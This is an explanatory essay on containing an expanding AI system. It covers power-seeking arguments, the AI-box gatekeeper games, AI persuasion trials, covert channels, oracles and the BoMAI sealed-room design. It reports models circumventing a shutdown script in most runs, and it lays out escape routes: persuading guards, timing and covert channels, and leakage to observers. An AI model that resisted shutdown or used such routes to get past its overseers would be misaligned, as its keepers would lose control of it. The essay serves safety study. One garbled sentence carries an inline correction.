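# Containment and separation as defences against a powerful, expanding AI system

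## What containment and separation mean, and why a system might expand

Containment, which writers on AI safety also call boxing, is a barrier around an AI system that limits what the system can sense, send and do. A sealed computer with no network connection is one example. Separation is a broader term for any physical or institutional barrier between an AI system and whatever people hope to protect from it. A border, a treaty or the distance to another planet can serve as separation. Most discussion of both concerns a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and keeps expanding.

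An optimiser is a system that searches for and carries out whatever actions best serve its goal. An expanding optimiser keeps acquiring computing power, energy, matter or influence because these serve its goal. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend, though philosophers define the term differently. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several of their definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define misalignment by goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith defines it by unintended behaviour that arises from a system's objectives. Misalignment also comes in degrees, and few people would try to contain a system that, in Thorstad's example, places slightly too much value on people drinking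 green tea. The case for containment and separation therefore also depends on the claim that a very capable system with almost any goal would tend to expand.

### Why more resources serve most goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it gives a very low rating to any plan that allows this. It gives higher ratings to plans that acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these make more chess possible, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from people. Nobody has to program the robot to seek survival or resources. Omohundro called these aims drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

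The talk also gives reasons to doubt barriers. Omohundro argues that if engineers blocked a system from rewriting its own code, a capable system would treat the block as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or run a layer it can change on top of the fixed code.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so great ability does not guarantee benevolence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better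 reasoning, better technology and more resources. Self-preservation need not depend on one machine surviving, because software can copy itself and a copy can pursue the same goal.

Bostrom doubts that a system would stop once it had enough, even if its goal were as small as making 32 paperclips. A system that maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) would still assign some tiny probability to having miscounted. It could reduce that probability by checking again, and more equipment would allow more checks. The gain shrinks each time but stays above zero, so the system goes on acquiring resources if doing so sacrifices nothing and no better action is available. Impatience does not end the process either. Suppose a self-copying space probe launched in year *t* uses resources worth *c* and brings in resources worth *b*, and the system discounts each future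 year by a factor *d*. The launch is worth (*b* − *c*)*dᵗ* today. If *b* is greater than *c*, this value shrinks as *t* grows but stays positive.

Bostrom grants that expanding may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents competing with others of similar power. A barrier that works has a similar effect, since it makes resources hard to get that would otherwise take almost no effort.

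### Whether a useful thing is a thing pursued

Thorstad begins his objection by pointing out a gap in Bostrom's formulation. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent will not necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

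Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalise the argument mathematically. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they prove that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, the best course of action keeps options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between entering a shutdown state permanently and entering a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six possible orders. In four of them the highest reward is inside the room, so a patient agent enters the room, and in the other two it shuts down. The more states the room contains, the larger the share of orders in which the agent enters it.

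Thorstad has several answers, and the one about counting seems to me-free readers of the theorem the most damaging.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "Thorstad has several answers, and the one about counting does the most damage."]

The model can be extended with a large closed network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward assignments then favour Dreamland over the room. If that is absurd because a capable agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown. Training also doesn't pick rewards by shuffling them among states. Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours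 for research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what a stronger system does.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that agents with randomly drawn goals lean towards power in several senses of this kind. But no such measure ranks every pair of options. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers A, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from B. An agent that values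 only one outcome prefers B, which gives it 1/4, compared with 1/9 from A. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will take without knowing its goals.

Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find near-absolute power attractive, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless it had to give up a lot to get it or its prospects were already good. So the argument for expansion is strongest for a system with a real chance of overpowering everyone else, and weaker in a world of many rivals.

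Experiments have not settled whether AI systems would try to keep themselves running. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the figure to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that no run involved serious harm. The models had a task to finish, and unclear instructions explain much of the result.

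Thorstad shows that an intelligent system with a goal will not necessarily expand, but he does not show that expansion is unlikely. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so it is worth asking what a barrier could do.

### Where the barrier stands

A barrier around the machine protects everyone, so a single failure exposes everyone. A barrier around critical systems, such as power grids or weapons controls, is meant to keep out a machine that is already active in the world, and each system needs its own defence. A barrier around people protects only those inside it. It creates an enclave, a group or territory kept apart from an AI system that is active elsewhere, which may be a remote community, a country or a colony on another planet.

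Bostrom's book deals mostly with the machine, and divides methods of control into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its aims. In 2014, the philosopher John Danaher summarised the first kind in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and the second in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*.

| Class | Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
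| Capability control | Boxing | Restricts physical action and the flow of information | Overlooked channels; human operators |
| Capability control | Incentives | Makes cooperation the best-paying course | Rewards depend on fallible people |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limits hardware, memory or data | Too much makes the system useless, too little leaves it dangerous |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut the project down at a warning sign | The system may evade them; developers may lose patience |
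| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Programs in rules or goals | Every rule meets cases its drafters missed |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Confines the goal to a narrow task | The system's idea of "narrow" may differ from ours |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Supplies a procedure for finding the right standards | A small error in the procedure may be disastrous |
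| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Raises the intelligence of a mind with acceptable motives | Existing flaws may grow |

Boxing is one of eight methods. Like barriers around critical systems or around people, it does not change the system's goal.

### Five questions about any barrier

How well a barrier protects depends on what crosses it, who can open it, how long it must hold, how large the gap in ability is, and whether the system has a reason to cross.

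A boxed AI must send out some information to be useful. Arbital's *AI boxing* describes the central difficulty as finding an output channel that cannot manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change events. Proofs of theorems chosen in advance might be safe to extract, but nobody knows how to use them to save the world. Information can also leave through side channels, which are routes the designers did not intend. An air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection, does not stop a processor from emitting radio waves, so Bostrom suggests adding a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them.

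People can open most barriers. Bostrom notes that a clever system might persuade or trick its gatekeeper, and developers may switch off a tripwire because it keeps interrupting their work. A country or a colony has many gatekeepers, who may disagree.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may build another without them. Delay can be enough if people use the time to reach a safer position. But an enclave meant to outlast an expanding optimiser would have to hold indefinitely.

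The gap in ability affects even the simplest defence, switching the system off. The guide quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who asks why people could not pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. They probably could if the system had not prepared for this. The gap also makes it harder to restrict what a system knows. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a great deal about other things.

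Designers can also try to remove the system's reason to cross the boundary. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the system values only secret reward tokens. The next token provides 99% of the utility still available, and each later one provides 99% of what then remains. Suppose defection brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation less than 1%. Defection yields at most 98.02% of the available utility in expectation, even if it secures every later token. Cooperation yields more than 98.01% from the next token alone, and the later tokens bring its total clearly above that of defection. The scheme fails if the system comes to expect its keepers to die, lose office or make mistakes, because seizing the tokens may then look safer than waiting for them.

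### A box that fails one day in a thousand

Suppose a box has a 0.1% chance of failing each day, whatever happened the day before. The chance that it survives *n* days is 0.999ⁿ, which is 69% for one year and 2.6% for ten years. It falls below one half after 693 days. If ten companies each run such a box and the boxes fail independently, the chance that all ten survive one year is also 2.6%, because both cases involve 3,650 box-days.

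Assuming a constant rate overstates the box's chance of holding if the system grows more capable, and understates it if defenders repair the faults they find. If the daily risk doubles every year, the chance of lasting three years drops from 33% to under 8%. If it halves every year, the chance of survival levels off at about 48%, however long the box must stand. In general, a box has some chance of holding forever only if the sum of the daily risks over all time is finite.

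Repair helps only if defenders notice a fault before it lets the system out, or survive the escape. It is also doubtful that boxes fail independently, because a single flaw may open all ten if they share one design. In the extreme case where they only ever fail together, the chance that all ten last the year rises to 69%, but any failure releases ten systems at once.

Even a daily risk of 0.1% would be hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher, testers would need about 3,000 days without a failure, counted across all boxes, using a system as capable as the one they meant to contain.

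## The AI-box experiment and the human gatekeeper

Most boxes have a gatekeeper, a person with the power to open them. The AI-box experiment is a role-playing game about whether an AI system could talk that person into opening the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised it in 2002 after repeated arguments with people who thought that sealed hardware and a text channel would be enough to contain a superintelligence. They could not imagine being persuaded to release one once they had resolved not to, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

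### The games and their rules

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments*. In each, two players typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay Nathan Russell $10, and later David McFadzean $20, if they kept him in the box, but both let him out.

These games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time, so Yudkowsky wrote a protocol afterwards. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to be convinced, argue illogically or drop out of character. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words does not count. The AI player can't offer money or anything else outside the game. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

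Some rules remove defences that a real laboratory could use. A single gatekeeper decides whether to open the box and can't consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also supplies the result of any test, so the gatekeeper can't report that a promised cancer cure killed the patients. Yudkowsky wanted to isolate one claim, that a mind far beyond ours could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but had no time to run such games himself.

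People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his total to three releases in five games. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Other players have had mixed results. According to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and many, but not all, let him out. A forum member called Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in 2013 and then won one. Tuxedage's report, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, also counts a win as gatekeeper. A third person read the log of the winning AI game and confirmed that it followed the rules. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI, one of which would have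 earned $750 for charity, making one release in four attempts. Tuxedage regarded AI victories as rare exceptions, though Corwin's results suggest otherwise.

### What so few games can show

Even one release shows that a gatekeeper's confidence is not a reliable defence. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superintelligence would persuade them. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player who also expected to win describes the same surprise at losing.

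We can't tell from the games how often gatekeepers would yield. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers, and most came from a small circle of people interested in the subject. Even if they had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Players may also be more likely to publish a surprising win than a dull loss. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

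It is also unclear how seriously the gatekeepers took their role. The one who released Yudkowsky in the third game later said he had gone in curious about the methods and intending not to care about the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong motive outside the game. Yudkowsky lost the next two games, which fits this explanation, but two games are far too few to confirm it. A real guard would have much more to fear from opening the box, and possibly more to gain, because a real system could offer actual cures or money.

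Yudkowsky kept the transcript secret because he thought readers would decide that the winning argument would not have worked on them, and overlook the different argument they might have faced. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in too easily, and future guards from learning from the exchange.

A commenter in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a gaming forum, gives real prisoners as a counterexample, since many of them presumably argue for their release. Prisons show that guards can withstand a great deal of argument from people of similar ability, but they are weaker evidence about a much more capable prisoner. The games have the same limitation because a human plays the AI. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) nevertheless concludes from the games that developers should not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations once it passes some level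 of intelligence, and should handle even its log files with great care once it passes a higher level. The games alone are weak evidence for that rule, but there is now better evidence on how well AI systems persuade.

### Trials with real AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. In the first two, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the issues, had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed the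 policy and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

The AI's advantage depended on how much text it could produce. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A box could impose the same limits on its text channel, but the system would still be as persuasive as very good human debaters, who did change people's minds.

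Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.

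One reason is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, the effect on them would be less than 0.06 standard deviations. A gatekeeper's situation is closer to that of the open conversation, because a boxed system can bring up its release whenever it is allowed to talk.

Earlier trials had found shifts of ten points or more in people's attitudes but had rarely measured what people did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

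### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

The participants in these trials were not acting as guards, had not promised to refuse, and would not lose their jobs for signing a petition. The petition results are also a reason not to estimate the probability that a guard opens the box from shifts in opinion. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause. If guards are similar, the most susceptible will be those who already have some sympathy for opening the box.

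Small average shifts can still matter when the event is rare. Suppose that guards' willingness to break the rule follows a bell curve, and that only those more than three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, would break it. If a conversation made every guard more willing by 0.36 standard deviations, about one in 240 would break it, which triples the risk. It is unknown whether a conversation can shift obedience to a rule as much as it shifts views on basic income.

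Training guards should help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, in which a short warning beforehand reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 46%. Guards would get far more than a short warning, but roughly half of the effect remained after this one. Guards also can't rely on noticing when a system misleads them. In the experiments against debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

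The effect of persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage also stopped endorsing the decision after thinking it over. A real system would have been out by then, so fading helps only if there is a delay between deciding to open the box and opening it. A few weeks might not be enough, since Velez and colleagues found in a side experiment on attitudes to social media that 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. The gatekeeper would also have to stop talking to the system during the delay.

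### Requiring several people to agree

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels and think the human weakness is manageable. They argue that an AI's attempts at persuasion may fail and that each one risks detection. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action (multi-party authorisation) and by splitting a secret key among several people so that none can use it alone.

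Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their report, calls it the stronger part of their case but doubts their claim that defenders can reliably make the chance of success "vanishingly small".

How much protection extra guards add depends largely on whether the guards fail independently. Suppose three guards must all agree to open the box, and each has a 10% chance of yielding to a given attempt. If one guard's yielding makes the others no more likely to yield, the chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a single argument works on all of them or on none, the chance stays at 10%, so the second and third guards add no protection.

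The truth probably lies somewhere between. If there is a 10% chance that the guards stand or fall together, and they are otherwise independent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 1.09%. That is eleven times the independent figure. More guards barely reduce it:

| Guards who must all agree | Fully independent | 10% chance that they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
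| 2 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

After the third guard, making the guards less alike helps more than adding another. A contributor to *AI in a box*, a forum discussion, proposes requiring unanimous agreement from people with fervent, opposed beliefs, so that an appeal to one conviction would not win over everyone. Guards with different employers, training and sources of information would serve the same purpose. They would still all be human, though, and a capable system might find a different argument for each of them. If it had a 90% chance of persuading each guard, three independent guards would all yield about 73% of the time.

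Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the system can try once a day, each of three independent guards has a 10% chance of yielding each day, and all three must yield on the same day, the chance that the box opens within 30 days is about 3%. If a guard who yields stays persuaded, the system can win them over one at a time, and the chance rises to 88%. Approvals should therefore expire quickly. Keeping the people who talk to the system apart from those who can open the box would also help, though the second group would then depend on reports from the first.

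The RAND argument also relies on detection. With three independent guards, at least one refuses in 99.9% of escape attempts and can report it. This could deter a system that expects its owners to shut it down after a failed attempt. But the guard has to recognise the conversation as an attempt, and the owners have to act on the report. Opening the box should require every guard's agreement, but any one guard should be able to shut the system down.

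### A gatekeeper who wants to open the box

Some gatekeepers may release a system without any persuasion from it. In the game, every release counts as a defeat, but people build powerful systems to use them, and a real gatekeeper may have good reasons to open the box. A company might earn much more from a system connected to the internet than from an isolated one, and its managers might also fear that a competitor will connect a similar system first. They could then sincerely conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

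A gatekeeper who comes to believe that a boxed AI is conscious may think it wrong to keep it there and feel a duty to release it. More training in the rules would not necessarily change that person's mind. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that Lemoine came to believe during the conversations that the model was sentient, and said so publicly. The model had persuaded him inadvertently. This is only one case, and Lemoine was not guarding a box and released nothing.

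Requiring several people to authorise release gives some protection against a willing gatekeeper. If one of three guards already wants to open the box and the other two each yield independently with probability 10%, the risk of release is 1%, ten times the risk when none of the three starts out willing. With two willing guards it is 10%. If the person who appoints the guards wants the box open, they can replace guards who refuse or abolish the rule. The power to appoint guards and change the rules therefore needs the same protection as the power to open the box, preferably provided by people who do not stand to profit from the system's release.

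## Boxes that only answer questions

A laboratory can make its guards' work easier by limiting what the system may send them. The best-known design of this kind is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Computer scientists ran into the basic difficulty with this approach decades ago, when they tried to stop ordinary programs from leaking data.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run any program and be certain that it sends information to nobody else. For example, a company might run its accounts through another firm's tax program, which needs the data, and want to be sure that none of it goes back to that firm.

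Some leaks are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. If it keeps any memory between calls, it can store the data and hand it over when the owner next uses it. It can also hide a few bits in the customer's bill, which the owner has to see.

Other leaks are harder to spot. Many operating systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is using it. A confined program can exploit this without writing anything to the file, by opening it to signal 1 and closing it to signal 0 while a cooperating program outside keeps trying to open it. Two more files serve as clocks, showing when each program is ready for the next bit. The confined program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which slows other programs in a pattern that one of them can measure. Lampson called this kind of side channel a covert channel.

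Covert channels work however faint the effect is, because coding methods can get a message reliably through a noisy line. Suppose the accomplice reads each bit correctly 51% of the time. Each reading then carries about 0.0003 bits of information. At a thousand readings a second, the channel can deliver up to 25,000 bits a day, or about a page of text. At that rate, sending out a large AI model, which might take up a terabyte, would take almost 900,000 years. A slow leak is therefore dangerous mainly because of the messages it can carry, and much less because the system might copy itself out.

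Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even routine help from the operating system can leak. The alternative is to let the customer decide in advance what every channel will show. The customer sets the bill beforehand, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until the load matches a set pattern. These measures reduce speed, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to cap how much the covert channels can carry. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that closing the other channels adds little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

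The customer in Lampson's confinement problem trusts the program's answer enough to want it, but fears that the program will leak data to an accomplice outside the box. Someone questioning a misaligned superintelligence also has to fear its answers, and Lampson's rules don't restrict what a program may tell its caller.

### Oracles and test containers

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI system that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They concede that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and much of their paper criticises methods for controlling it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people may fall into traps, yield to manipulation or come to depend on the oracle. It still calls oracles strictly safer than general AI systems, and suggests many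 further precautions.

That comparison is right if everything else stays the same, because a system that can both talk and act can do whatever an oracle can do by talking. But in practice, people may trust an oracle because it is in a box, and carry out plans that they would never have let a machine carry out itself. Dependence is also hard to guard against. A government that had followed an oracle's economic forecasts for ten years with good results would find it difficult to ignore the next one.

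One precaution is to reset the oracle after every answer. Lampson set the same rule for confined programs, which must keep nothing from one call to the next. A reset oracle can't build up a picture of its questioner, but it also can't learn from its mistakes or work on a problem over many sessions.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applies Lampson's confinement problem to AI and proposes a protocol for confining a superintelligence more securely while still letting people benefit from what it produces. Yampolskiy claims only that the protocol "might delay" the harm. The main output restriction that later writers took from this work is that the system should choose between fixed answers and never write its own.

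*The AGI Containment Problem*, which Yampolskiy wrote with James Babcock and János Kramár, is about testing a system before anyone uses it. Test problems go into the container and measurements come out. The three researchers distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, but concede that testing may be unsafe once a system reaches human-level intelligence. In a follow-up, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) offer guidelines for building such containers in software to guard against information leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside.

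Testing a system can require much less output than consulting it, since the developers may only need to know whether it passed. A test container is therefore easier to seal than an oracle's box. However, a system that recognises the test can behave well until it is over, and developers who see only a short report have little chance of noticing this.

### Chalmers's argument against a leakproof box

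The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless. The best box he can think of is a simulated world inside a computer, with laws that allow nothing to get out. AI systems could live there and design more capable successors while people watched to see whether the results were benign. But whatever those people see is information that has left the box, and a simulation that nobody observes, though it may be safe, is useless. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on this argument, Chalmers adds that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes.

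A system that can talk to the people watching it may persuade them to open the box. Forbidding conversation isn't enough, because a system that has read human writing can work out how its watchers think, then act in whatever way will make them release it. The designers would therefore also have to keep out information about people. They can't do this completely, because the quirks of the simulated world they built reveal something about them. Even without such clues, a superintelligence might make plans based on the possibility that its world has designers. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will.

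Useful information can change what people do without its source being dangerous, as with a thermometer. A system can use its output to escape only if the output is rich enough to steer people and the system has some reason to steer them. Designers can try to remove either condition.

Chalmers himself thinks a simulated world would be worthwhile for early, less capable systems. People could study them for a while before giving them any power, and the computer running the simulation would also limit how fast they could improve. His argument is strongest against using a box to hold a superintelligence permanently.

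### Answers from a short list

If people write eight possible answers and the system may only pick one, each answer carries at most three bits of information, because three yes-or-no choices can single out one option in eight. That is too little to convey an argument, a threat or computer code.

Oracles, which only answer questions, can still be valuable. Suppose a laboratory has eight candidate drugs, knows that one of them works, and needs a year to test each. Finding the right one by testing them in random order takes four and a half years on average. An oracle that names it correctly cuts this to one year.

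The same limit on the number of bits also caps how much the system can raise the chance of a disaster. Suppose people would otherwise have picked one of the eight options at random. They would have picked the worst one time in eight, so a system that always picks it makes a disaster at most eight times as likely. The cap doesn't limit how bad the disaster could be, so it is reassuring if all eight options are harmless drugs, and much less so if they are designs for a reactor that people will build without further checks.

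The cap weakens quickly as questions accumulate. With eight options per question, ten answers can form about a billion combinations, which is too many for people to vet, even though they can vet the eight options for a single question. The system can then make a disaster up to a billion times as likely as random answers would. Resetting the system between questions makes it harder for it to coordinate its answers, but a question that mentions earlier answers restores some of its ability to do so.

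The channel also has to be as narrow as its designers think. If the system can choose when to reply, and an observer can distinguish a thousand different delays, it can send 8,000 possible messages instead of eight. A crash or refusal acts as a ninth answer. The box should therefore release every answer at a fixed time and substitute one of the eight options if the system fails to choose.

*The AGI Containment Problem* credits the multiple-choice idea to Yampolskiy and regards it as effective but crippling. The system can only choose among answers people have already thought of, so it could never propose a new cure. People could get a new idea out of it by having it choose one piece of text after another, but a page of 3,000 characters would take about 8,000 answers of three bits each. This would recreate an ordinary text channel and remove the protection of a short list.

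### A sealed room and a reward that stops at the door

A designer who wants longer answers can try to remove the system's reason to influence the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design of this kind, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI is a reinforcement learning system, which means it learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward.

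BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges, called steps. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves, so BoMAI receives a reward of zero for every remaining step. The operator can then leave, and the next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

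BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so taking over the world afterwards would add nothing. For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.9 at each. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the sixth step and carry out some scheme, it collects 5.4 instead of 9, so it would do better to persuade the operator to stay.

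The reward tokens in Bostrom's scheme work only while the system expects its keepers to honour them. BoMAI doesn't need such an expectation, because it optimises only for reward in the current episode. Its box also has to do less than most, since it only needs to stop information from leaving until the episode ends, when the operator leaves with everything BoMAI wrote.

### How BoMAI might misunderstand its reward

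BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false and dangerous. It compares many world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will receive, and plans with the one it currently finds most probable. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. Under the second model, however, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the stored number.

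Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory during an episode. If a model needs *ℓ* cells of memory, its starting weight is proportional to *βˡ*, where the designers choose *β* between 0 and 1. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more cells than one that tracks only the room and treats the rest of the world as frozen until the episode ends. With *β* at one half, twenty extra cells make a model about a million times less probable at the start. If the two models predict equally well, later evidence doesn't change that ratio.

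Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on events outside the room that BoMAI's actions caused in the same episode. Their main safety theorem is that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. They call BoMAI "asymptotically unambitious", meaning that it stops seeking power outside the room after some finite number of episodes.

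Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn enough from this, which happens less and less often. They expect BoMAI to end up far better than the mentor, because they doubt that anyone learns everything they could from what they observe. If they are right, the design is very useful for such a tight box, because the operator can ask for a whole research plan and read it in full.

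### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the true description of the world to be among the models that BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI consider an enormous class of programs, so it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, which no computer could do. They compare BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive method for playing games that was also impractical but came before successful game-playing programs.

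The proof also assumes that every dangerous model that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible, because tracking more of the world should take more memory, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove it. As preliminary evidence, they found the smallest neural network that did better than the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer of this network had 20 units for a task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. The pattern is uneven, since a task with three variables needed only eight units. These are also separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about a model of a room and a model of the same room with its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing that case next.

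Cohen and colleagues require that no information leave the room during an episode. In their design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A Faraday cage surrounds the outer concrete box. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole installation, including the operator. Sound travelling through the solid support is the hardest leak to stop, so part of the support dampens vibrations and another part masks what remains with random noise. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether someone outside could locate the operator by the neutrinos that a human body blocks, and note that a body blocks about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the installation.

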